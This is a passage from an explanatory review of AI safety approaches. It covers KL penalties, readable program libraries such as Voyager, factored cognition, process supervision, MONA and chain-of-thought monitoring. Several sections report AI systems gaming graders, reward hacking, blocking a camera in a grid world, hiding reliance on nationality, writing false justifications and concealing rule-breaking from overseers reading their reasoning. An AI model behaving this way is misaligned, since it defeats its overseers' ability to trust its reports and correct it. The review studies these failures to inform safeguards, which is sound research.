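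A later design puts the caution in the agent's expectations about reward instead of its model of people. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose models of the world also allow for a huge loss, −*L*. After a long run of high rewards, the risk of that loss makes an untried scheme unattractive. If *L* is 10,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the loss cancels ten steps of perfect reward. When the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

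Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's average shortfall from its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that its optimising part never triggers a simple, checkable event before a mentor has. The second result addresses the simple unprecedented events that the earlier theorem relies on, though the agent still needs mentors to be available.

### Other ways the penalty fails

Real imitators can also be overconfident in new situations, the opposite of the ideal imitator's fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied imitators for simulated robots. Each imitator predicted an average action and a spread σ around it. In situations far from the demonstrations, the spread shrank almost to zero. Part of the penalty for moving an action a distance *x* from the predicted average is *x*²/(2σ²), so cutting the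 spread from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that part 100 times as large.

The penalty forced the robots towards the imitator's overconfident guesses about situations the demonstrator had never met, which made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose predictions become less certain further from the demonstrations. The theorem's imitator leaves every simple behaviour open, but a builder therefore can't assume that a neural network will do the same. An overconfident imitator is hardly safer, though, because the penalty enforces guesses that may be wrong.

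A perfect model of people would not remove every problem, because the score may contain very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the outcome depends on how quickly such errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that once in 10<sup>12</sup> times, people do something that earns a reward of a million by mistake. A system that does it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like people, has a divergence from them of only 0.02 but gains 1,000 in average reward. If large errors are common enough (technically, if their distribution is heavy-tailed), some policies reach any level of reward this way while being no more useful than the base model. Errors in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, in which case the penalty can work, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

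Another limitation is that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). If people are equally likely to take two actions, the policy's choice between them depends only on the score, even when the score ranks the worse action higher.

A penalty strong enough to prevent cheating may also prevent improvement. In coding tests described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to exploit the program that graded its work, doing so 49.8% of the time under the instructions used in training. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its level before training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a related penalty.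 When the best policy was far from the trusted one, no penalty strength both stopped the cheating and allowed the improvement.

### Whether developers still use it

Several developers who publish their methods have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, which Cohen and colleagues described as universal among leading language models. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, removes it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. The method rewards a correct final answer with 1 and anything else with −1, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none sometimes works better for mathematics.

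Others keep the penalty, often for reasons unrelated to human-like behaviour. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model failed catastrophically without it. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty reasoned better for most of the training but did worse on general tests, apparently because it had lost earlier knowledge. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left the penalty out because the two graphics processors used for training couldn't hold a second copy of the model to compare against.

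A developer who includes the penalty may still not get its effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analysed several ways of coding it and showed that one is equivalent to having no penalty.

Some researchers make the reward model cautious instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Systems trained with an ordinary reward model did much better when the KL penalty was included, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. Dropping the penalty and relying on a pessimistic reward model may prevent some cheating, but it gives up the link to human behaviour that was supposed to make the system predictable.

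None of these publications shows how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their strongest models. Developers who do publish their methods now adjust the penalty for stability, memory and test scores. A builder who wanted to use it as a safety limit would have to choose its strength on other grounds.

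## Building systems from small readable programs

Conjecture's later plan starts from small programs that people can read, whereas imitators, KL penalties and quantilisers all start from an opaque model of what people do. The plan is to get new abilities by combining these programs rather than by training a larger model. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, call the result cognitive software. Each program should do something that "you could write down on a sheet of paper" and expect an intern to manage reasonably well.

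Suppose a pharmacy wants software to check prescriptions. It could give each prescription to a large model and ask whether to fill it. Or it could write a separate instruction for each part of the job: copy out the drug and dose, check the dose against the highest safe dose, check whether the drug reacts with anything else the patient takes, and ask the doctor if either check fails. Ordinary code can do the checks, so a language model only has to interpret the doctor's notes. If the system passes a dangerous dose, the pharmacist can find the step that failed and correct it.

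An instruction can be readable even when the reasoning needed to follow it isn't. An experienced pharmacist could follow the instruction "Query anything that looks odd", but only by using intuition that nobody can fully explain. A language model given the same instruction would rely on opaque computation. A builder therefore has to keep splitting the task until little of it depends on intuition, and nobody knows in advance which tasks can be split this way.

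### Tactics and CTAC

Leahy and Alfour argue that readable code keeps people accountable. If a programmer at a social network wrote a line that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the people who approved it. A neural network could have the same effect without containing any such line.

Their roadmap has five phases, which they expected to overlap:

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
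|---|---|---|
| 1. Tactics | A platform for running small AI programs | Built and open to users |
| 2. CTAC | A language that mixes code with requests to a model | Early proof of concept, most features still planned |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | A library of parts that grows but stays manageable | Planned, with some debugging tools in internal use |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teaching a model facts and checking what it learns from them | Internal research; Empty Language Models were speculation |
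| 5. Cognitive emulation | Programs that solve problems as people do | Some work reported, but no method described |

On Tactics, a user can write a one-line program that asks a language model for the name of a fluffy mammal and stores the answer. The platform lets other programs use each program and handles databases and logins. Leahy and Alfour say such chores had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had. Tactics makes small programs easier to build, but it does nothing by itself to make them predictable.

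CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, is inspired by Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Coq user directs a proof with commands called tactics. For example, one tactic splits the task of proving a claim for every whole number into proving that it holds for zero and proving that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Coq's tactic language, Ltac, tracks the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. Its "try" command runs a tactic and restores the proof to its earlier state if the tactic fails.

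Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for programs that use language models. In most programming languages, a programmer would have to write a lot of awkward code to save and restore everything a failed step had changed. They also imagined commands that would pick the most relevant tactic for a situation, pause a program for human review when its recent record seemed wrong, or turn a record of successful work into a new tactic.

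The comparison with Coq has limits. Coq checks every finished proof, so a bad tactic can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Most tasks have no such checker, so a program may summarise a contract wrongly without appearing to fail. Restoring a program's earlier state also doesn't undo its effects elsewhere, such as an email it has already sent.

### Voyager's library of skills

The third phase is about handling more tasks without making any single part more complicated. The roadmap's main example is Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used the language model GPT-4 to write short JavaScript programs, called skills, that control the character. GPT-4 never controls it directly. The system works as follows:

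1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the character's surroundings and possessions and on which tasks have succeeded or failed so far.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, suggests a general approach. The system compares this suggestion with the descriptions of its stored skills and retrieves the five closest.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can use the retrieved skills.
4. The system runs the program. GPT-4 then revises it using any error messages and reports from the game, such as a list of missing materials.
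5. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the system stores the program with a description. If four rounds of revision fail, the system moves on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other systems tested. It made a diamond tool in one run out of three, which it never did without the library. Wang and colleagues then put the character in a new world with no possessions and set four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each:

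| | Successes out of 12 | Average rounds needed, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 to 39 |
| AutoGPT alone | 0 | – |

AutoGPT, a separate system that splits goals into smaller ones, could use Voyager's skills because they are ordinary code. A person can read them for the same reason. An agent that stored what it had learned in a neural network's parameters would offer neither advantage.

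The library made Voyager more capable but didn't replace a strong model. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea of gaining ability by combining programs instead of using a larger model.

The library also accumulated overly specific skills. Leahy and Alfour looked through the skills from one run and found sensible ones, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", alongside "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A programmer would replace most of the mining skills with one that takes the ore, the number and the tool as inputs. GPT-4 had been instructed to write generic, reusable programs, but the system had no step for merging or deleting skills. Near-duplicates make a library harder to review, and someone who corrects a mistake in one copy may leave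 it in the others. The system also retrieves five skills for a new task, and near-duplicates could take up several of those places.

### Checking before, during and after a run

A version of Voyager that used a computer's keyboard and mouse could learn to do almost anything, and Leahy and Alfour consider such a system unsafe by default. But its skills would still be readable code, and Leahy and Alfour describe three points at which a person could check that code. Suppose the system has written a program to clear old files from a company's computers.

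- Before the run, a reviewer reads the code and sees that it deletes every file that nobody has opened for a year.
- During the run, a monitor pauses the program when it is about to delete more than a hundred files, and waits for someone to approve.
- After the run, an investigator reads the record of each step and finds out why the tax records disappeared.

The first check can prevent harm, but the reviewer may not think of the tax records. The second requires someone to choose a sensible limit and be available. The third comes too late for anything irreversible, though it can prevent a repeat. If the program asks a language model which files look important, the reviewer can't predict its answer from the code, so the second and third checks matter more.

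Once a library holds thousands of skills, people can't read all of them closely, so Leahy and Alfour want AI to take over some of the reviewing, using what expert reviewers have taught it. Voyager shows the value and the risk of this. It used a copy of GPT-4 to judge whether tasks were complete, and it found 73% fewer items without that copy. But the copy made mistakes, such as not recognising that obtaining spider string meant the character had beaten a spider.

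Images also make these systems harder to review. The version of GPT-4 that Voyager used accepted only text, so people had to point out errors in the shapes of Voyager's buildings. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends the system to use visual information. A reviewer would need to see the images as well as the code, and still wouldn't know what the model had noticed in them.

### Teaching a model one fact at a time

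Some abilities don't suit small programs. A writing style is painful to put into rules, and a quick task may not be worth a long chain of steps. In these cases Leahy and Alfour would change the language model itself, through a process they call deliberate teaching. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, test whether the model had learned it and what else had changed, and undo the change if the model had drawn an unwanted conclusion.

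The model trained on archaic bird names shows why the second test matters. A developer who tested it only on birds would have missed its false claim about the number of US states. Leahy and Alfour give another example of unwanted learning, in which a model picks up human psychology from programmers' code comments. Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about human models would apply to such a model.

An existing model contains far more knowledge than anyone can list. Leahy and Alfour therefore imagine Empty Language Models, which would first learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needs, and record both those facts and what the model generalised from them. Nobody knows whether patterns and facts can be separated this cleanly, since a model that has learned how people reason about medicines has probably also learned some facts about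 them. Testing each fact separately would also miss conclusions the model draws from several facts together, and 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs to test.

Conjecture thought training such a model would be too expensive and worked on retraining existing ones instead. Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" on predicting how a model would generalise, but gave no measurements.

The final phase is emulation of human problem-solving. Their most concrete goal for it is to collect the techniques that mathematicians use to find proofs and make them reusable in software. Mathematicians pass on many of these techniques by word of mouth. They left their own account of human thinking for another occasion. The first four phases are about making systems readable, so a builder could complete them all without making a system that reasons like a person.

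### Splitting a question between workers

Factored cognition, a closely related idea, means solving a hard problem by splitting it into questions that separate workers can answer without knowing about the rest. If the workers exchange only short written questions and answers, an overseer can read everything that passes between them.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks too hard for any person to judge. A person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with slightly harder questions in the next round.

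One of their test tasks is to find where an item ends up after repeated applications of a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item. With 13 applications, for example, the question splits into where the item is after six, where it goes from there after another six, and where one more takes it. Each question about six applications splits into two about three, and so on. If every question splits in two, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 small questions, so a model that learned to answer the original question directly would do work that otherwise requires answering all of them.

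The method succeeded on five such puzzles and learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that people can split real problems this way.

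The finished model is also no more readable than any other network. Training discards the division into parts, and the model may solve the problem in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues see this as a strength, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. Conjecture would keep the parts in the finished system, which preserves the record but gives up that efficiency.

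Ought tested whether people can divide work this way. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers worked on 40 math problems. Each person had ten minutes to continue from the notes and code that earlier people had left. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. After 48 hours of work in total, the programmers had solved four problems.

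The result is weak evidence against factored cognition, because the players were inexperienced and many problems received little attention. It does show how hard it can be to continue someone else's work in a short time. One player recalled making the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. In the longest chain, a wrong line of code remained after the 41st person's turn. Any of these programmers could have read the line, but spotting the mistake required understanding both the problem and the rest of the code.

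In a more encouraging later experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments about film reviews, showing each person a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Without this breakdown, people did no better than chance at judging whether a claim was true, but they did better than chance with one or two levels of supporting steps because they could spot implausible steps in arguments for false claims. This worked for only some arguments, and Ought warned of weaknesses in the method.

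### Finding the step that failed

By 2023 Ought was using language models as the workers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, improved programs that answer questions about research papers. The original program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked a language model to answer from it. The researchers recorded the input and output of every step, found the steps that caused wrong answers, and rewrote or split those steps. Accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing rose on every task:

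| Task | Original program | Best revised program | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What the placebo was | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments a paper reports | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups each trial compared | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well patients kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing research | 38% | 69% | 100 |

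In the placebo task, the original program misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. Each time, the first step had missed the paragraph where this was clearest. Reppert and colleagues therefore made the program ask about every paragraph and combine the answers. They also added steps modelled on their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe what each received, decide whether any of it looks like a placebo, and check whether patients could tell which group they were in.

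According to the record, these human-like steps contributed almost nothing. Whenever they identified a likely placebo, they also found that patients might have known about it, and answered "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from asking about each paragraph, which few human readers would have the patience to do. The readable design made this easy to discover, but the result is weak support for copying human reasoning.

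Splitting the work further didn't always help either. On the question of how well patients kept to their treatment, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding a step that discarded unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54%, and so did adding a step that supplied missing context. Showing the model examples of expert answers, instead of adding these steps, raised it to 70%.

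Divided programs have one clear advantage over a model's written reasoning because the builder decides what each step receives. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, readers could hardly tell which sentences of a model's written reasoning affected later ones. In a divided program, if one request to the model produces some reasoning, and a second request contains only that reasoning and the model has no other way to work out the answer, then the answer must depend on that reasoning. This doesn't hold if the second request contains enough information to solve the problem directly, or if the model already knows the answer.

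### Whether readable parts make a readable whole

Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle programmer's story that counts against their own assumption. Oracle's database has millions of lines of code, controlled by thousands of settings that affect one another in undocumented ways. According to the programmer, nobody understands the whole. After changing a single line, developers spend days running millions of tests, then adjust settings until the tests pass. A programmer can read any of the lines, so the difficulty must come from how the lines interact.

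Even a few parts can interact badly. Suppose a pharmacy system has three steps, and a doctor prescribes 60 mg a day of a brand that exists only as a slow-release tablet. The first step replaces the brand with the drug's general name, which no longer shows that the tablet is slow-release. The second confirms that 60 mg a day is a safe dose. The third chooses ordinary tablets from stock, which release the whole dose at once. Every step has followed its instructions, and a reviewer who read the steps one at a time might approve all three.

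Software engineers partly solve this problem with type systems. A type system lets a programmer declare what kind of information each part of a program accepts, and rejects any program that breaks these rules before anyone runs it. If the third step required every prescription to state how the tablet releases the drug, the type system would reject a program that connected it to the first step. Leahy and Alfour recommend type systems for this reason, but someone can only require the detail after realising that it matters.

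They also suggest measuring complexity and keeping it low. One measure they mention, cyclomatic complexity, is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions in a program plus one. A program with ten such decisions in a row scores only 11 but can have 1,024 different routes through it, so a low score doesn't mean that a reviewer can consider every route.

Errors also accumulate. If a task needs 100 correct answers and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Some designs, such as the placebo program, avoid this by asking overlapping questions, so that one wrong answer matters less. Reppert and colleagues also cite research in which models that answered every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Builders therefore have to test the whole system as well as each part.

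### Opaque computation inside each part

Every request to a language model brings back the kind of computation that Conjecture wanted to avoid. In Voyager, GPT-4 chooses the tasks, writes the programs and judges the results, and only the programs are readable. Even the improved method of choosing paragraphs in *Iterated Decomposition* relies on a language model, ranking each paragraph by how low a probability the model assigns to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The probability is easy to use, but nobody can say how the network computed it.

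A builder can still limit what an opaque part does by restricting its inputs and outputs. If a request covers one paragraph and the program accepts only "placebo", "no placebo" or "unclear" in reply, the model can do no worse than give the wrong answer. A request that returns a program, as in Voyager, has no such limit unless something else restricts what that program may do. Restricting inputs and outputs is probably the best reply to the objection, because it limits the effects of the computation without requiring anyone to understand it.

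The reply is weaker when many parts use the same model. One blind spot in the model may affect all of a hundred requests, and a copy that checks the others may have it too. The 37% success rate was calculated for independent errors, but a shared error could cause every part to fail at once, and the resulting agreement could make the answers look more trustworthy. Using different models would help only if their mistakes differed. Empty Language Models would address the problem more directly by letting builders know what each model had learned, but Conjecture hadn't built one.

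Builders can also replace the model with ordinary code wherever the task allows. Reppert and colleagues wrote a simple program that looks for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", a term for trials in which patients know what they are taking. It classified 94% of the trials correctly, nearly matching the 98% of the program that ran a language model on every paragraph. Anyone could predict the simple program's answer by searching for the same words. But it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 65% for the program that used the model.

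## Judging the steps instead of the result

A developer who rewards a system only for its results leaves it free to use any method that produces them. Suppose an online pharmacy trains an assistant to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer closes one. The assistant might solve the customer's problem, or it might ask for so many forms that the customer gives up. Both methods earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning strengthens whichever closes more complaints. After enough training, the assistant may use a method that nobody at the pharmacy thought of or understands.

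Process supervision rewards the steps. A judge (a person or a trained model) scores each one, so the assistant loses reward for a pointless form even if the customer then gives up. For a piece of work with *T* steps, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two kinds of reward roughly as

$$R_{\text{result}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{steps}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

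where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the judge's score for step *t*, given the problem and the steps so far. In a program built from small readable parts, the builder writes the steps. Here the model chooses its own steps, and people influence them only through the scores. But people are unlikely to approve of steps they can't follow, so this training should favour methods they understand.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

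Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used school word problems. One version of the language model learned to imitate solutions that people had written. Another was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version made 96 attempts at every test problem. The researchers then either took the most common answer or used a checker, a second model trained to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer.

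| | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on right answers, most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained on human solutions, most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Trained on right answers, with checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Trained on human solutions, with checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two versions got about as many answers right, but the one trained on human solutions made far fewer mistakes in its steps. The other version reached the right answer in one solution despite writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough, because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only faults that both raters saw, and 31.7% if it counted faults that either rater saw.

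The checker learned only from final answers, but it ended up judging steps too. Its verdicts matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time and the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, presumably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When Uesato and colleagues took the version trained on right answers and rewarded it with the checker's score instead, its faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In the pharmacy example, by contrast, a pointless form does help to close the complaint.

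*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers trained a checker to predict those labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give about 0.09, so a single doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. On questions from recent exams, with 100 attempts at each, this checker picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained on results and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

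Safety measures often make a system perform worse, an effect called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues said that process supervision improved performance, at least in mathematics, and so had a negative alignment tax. However, they used the checker only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with it, so the study can't show what a model would learn to write under such training.

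### Why developers reward results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-documented example of judging the result instead of the steps. DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for answers that matched the known one, for code that passed a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

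DeepSeek tried judging steps and gave it up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step was right. It also found that, in large-scale reinforcement learning, the model learns to exploit a trained judge's errors, so the judge needs retraining. A program that compares two numbers offers much less to exploit. DeepSeek also expected human examples to limit the model by preventing "the exploration of superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways", which Conjecture would regard as a reason to use them.

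When only the result is rewarded, a failed solution of 200 steps earns zero whether the mistake was in step 3 or step 190. Researchers therefore keep trying to add information about steps without paying people to label them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program works. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to label each step and then predict whether the answer is right, rewarding it only for that final prediction.

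These methods make step-by-step feedback easier to produce, but if the labels ultimately come from results, a step that no person could follow may score well as long as it tends to lead to right answers. The original safety argument depended on people judging the steps. Outsiders can't tell how much the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn from judgements of steps.

### Learning from one step at a time

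Scoring every step doesn't prevent cheating if the system also learns from what happens later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives earlier steps credit for later rewards, so it reinforces innocent-looking steps that set up cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit.

At step *i*, an ordinary system learns to choose the action that maximises

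$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

where the *r*'s are rewards and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later ones count. A MONA system learns to maximise only

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the judge's estimate of how much the step will help later. The judge makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the judge in advance.

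In one experiment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for variety, and the program earned reward for passing them. Suppose the problem is to say whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten tests that all use such triangles are perfectly correct, but a program that always answers "true" will pass them. The experiment gave the tests a tenth of the weight of the program. If an honest program would pass 70% of a varied set of tests, the rewards are:

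| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests under ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit for the tests under MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA favours neither kind. In the real experiment, ordinary training did produce easy tests and poor programs. It earned more measured reward than MONA but did worse on good tests that the model hadn't written. Both methods used the same rewards, and the model tried the easy tests during training under both. Farquhar and colleagues had first told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

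In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though its rewritten text hardly ever mentioned nationality. Changing only the nationality on the form made its decisions much worse. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

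MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. The builder has to keep steps small enough for the judge to evaluate. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so a model that had already acquired a dishonest character might cheat anyway.

### When the judge lacks foresight

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the judge has perfect foresight. A more realistic judge might estimate how well a human expert would do from each position. MONA would then choose the move that leaves the expert best placed, whether or not it is the expert's usual move, which an imitator would copy. They also proved that MONA with this kind of judge does at least as well as the expert, so in principle it can improve on human performance using only human foresight.

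A poor judge reduces performance. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world should push one box into a hole, but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. As the judge's estimates became less accurate, an agent that learned from only one step at a time stopped doing the task reliably. Letting it learn from several steps restored its performance, but with too many it learned to block the camera.

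Even a good judge will reject a brilliant step that nobody understands yet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake. A MONA system would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can still do only limited harm, and they suggest better monitoring first.

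Showing the judge what each step leads to can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, when the researchers replaced the judge's prediction with the actual decision of a fixed copy of the model, the trained model again learned to use nationality. The judge therefore has to predict the consequences, even though observing them would be easier.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA in the grid world with a more realistic judge, one that learned from examples. In the original data, ordinary training led the agent to cheat by blocking the camera 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained using MONA with a perfect judge did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In the best run with the learned judge, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run used about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million originally, and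 an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. It is still unclear whether an imperfect judge can train a useful system.

### Copying thoughts as well as actions

Another way to influence how a system works is to show it how people think. Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed this in *Thought Cloning* (2023). Their method extends behaviour cloning with records of what the demonstrator was thinking, in words. One part of the network learns to write the thought, and another learns to choose an action given that thought. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

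$$-\ln p(\text{action}\mid\text{situation, thought})\;-\;\alpha\,\ln p(\text{thought}\mid\text{situation})$$

where α sets how much the thoughts matter. Hu and Clune tested the method in a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions. It learned faster than behaviour cloning, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less familiar. They could also halt the agent when it stated a plan they had forbidden, which prevented nearly all the forbidden actions in their tests.

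However, Hu and Clune generated the thoughts in this experiment from a program that solves the tasks, not from people, so each thought matched the action that followed. People who think aloud leave out much of what they do by intuition, so a system trained on their commentary would have to fill those gaps with opaque computation.

Training on written solutions applies the same idea to mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that it nearly halved the rate of faulty steps before they added a checker. DeepSeek also used a little of this training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the final R1 the company collected thousands of examples of more conversational, human-like reasoning. It trained the model on these before returning to reinforcement learning.

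### Written reasoning as a partial version of the proposal

Reasoning models already do some of what Conjecture wants, because they work through problems in language people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, calls this a "unique opportunity" for safety. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so a long calculation has to pass through the text, where an overseer may notice an intention to misbehave.

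Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer who reads the text will miss some misbehaviour, and they recommend using this kind of oversight alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the opportunity to oversee models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that process supervision may require training the written reasoning itself, which could make that text worse evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a judge penalises every mention of a shortcut, a model may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. DeepSeek judged the helpfulness of R1's answers without looking at the reasoning, to avoid interfering with it, but its safety reward covered the reasoning as well.

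Even without such a penalty, the text may omit factors that influence the decision. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still used nationality without mentioning it, probably because it was already unlikely to mention it.

### Whether the text reflects what drives the answer

Levy and colleagues found that readers can hardly tell which sentences of a model's reasoning affect later ones. A more basic problem is that the real reason for an answer may not be in the text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test from April 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded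 models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

The 25% figure probably overstates the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

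Results from agents are less reassuring. In July 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes broke the rules to finish a task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not discuss the rule-breaking in their reasoning, and that some wrote almost nothing at the step where it happened. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

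Reading the reasoning can make an overseer less accurate. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, one OpenAI model reviewed records of another's violations. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or say how many records it used. The reasoning may have made the actions look acceptable by giving a plausible explanation for them. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

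### Whether it stays readable

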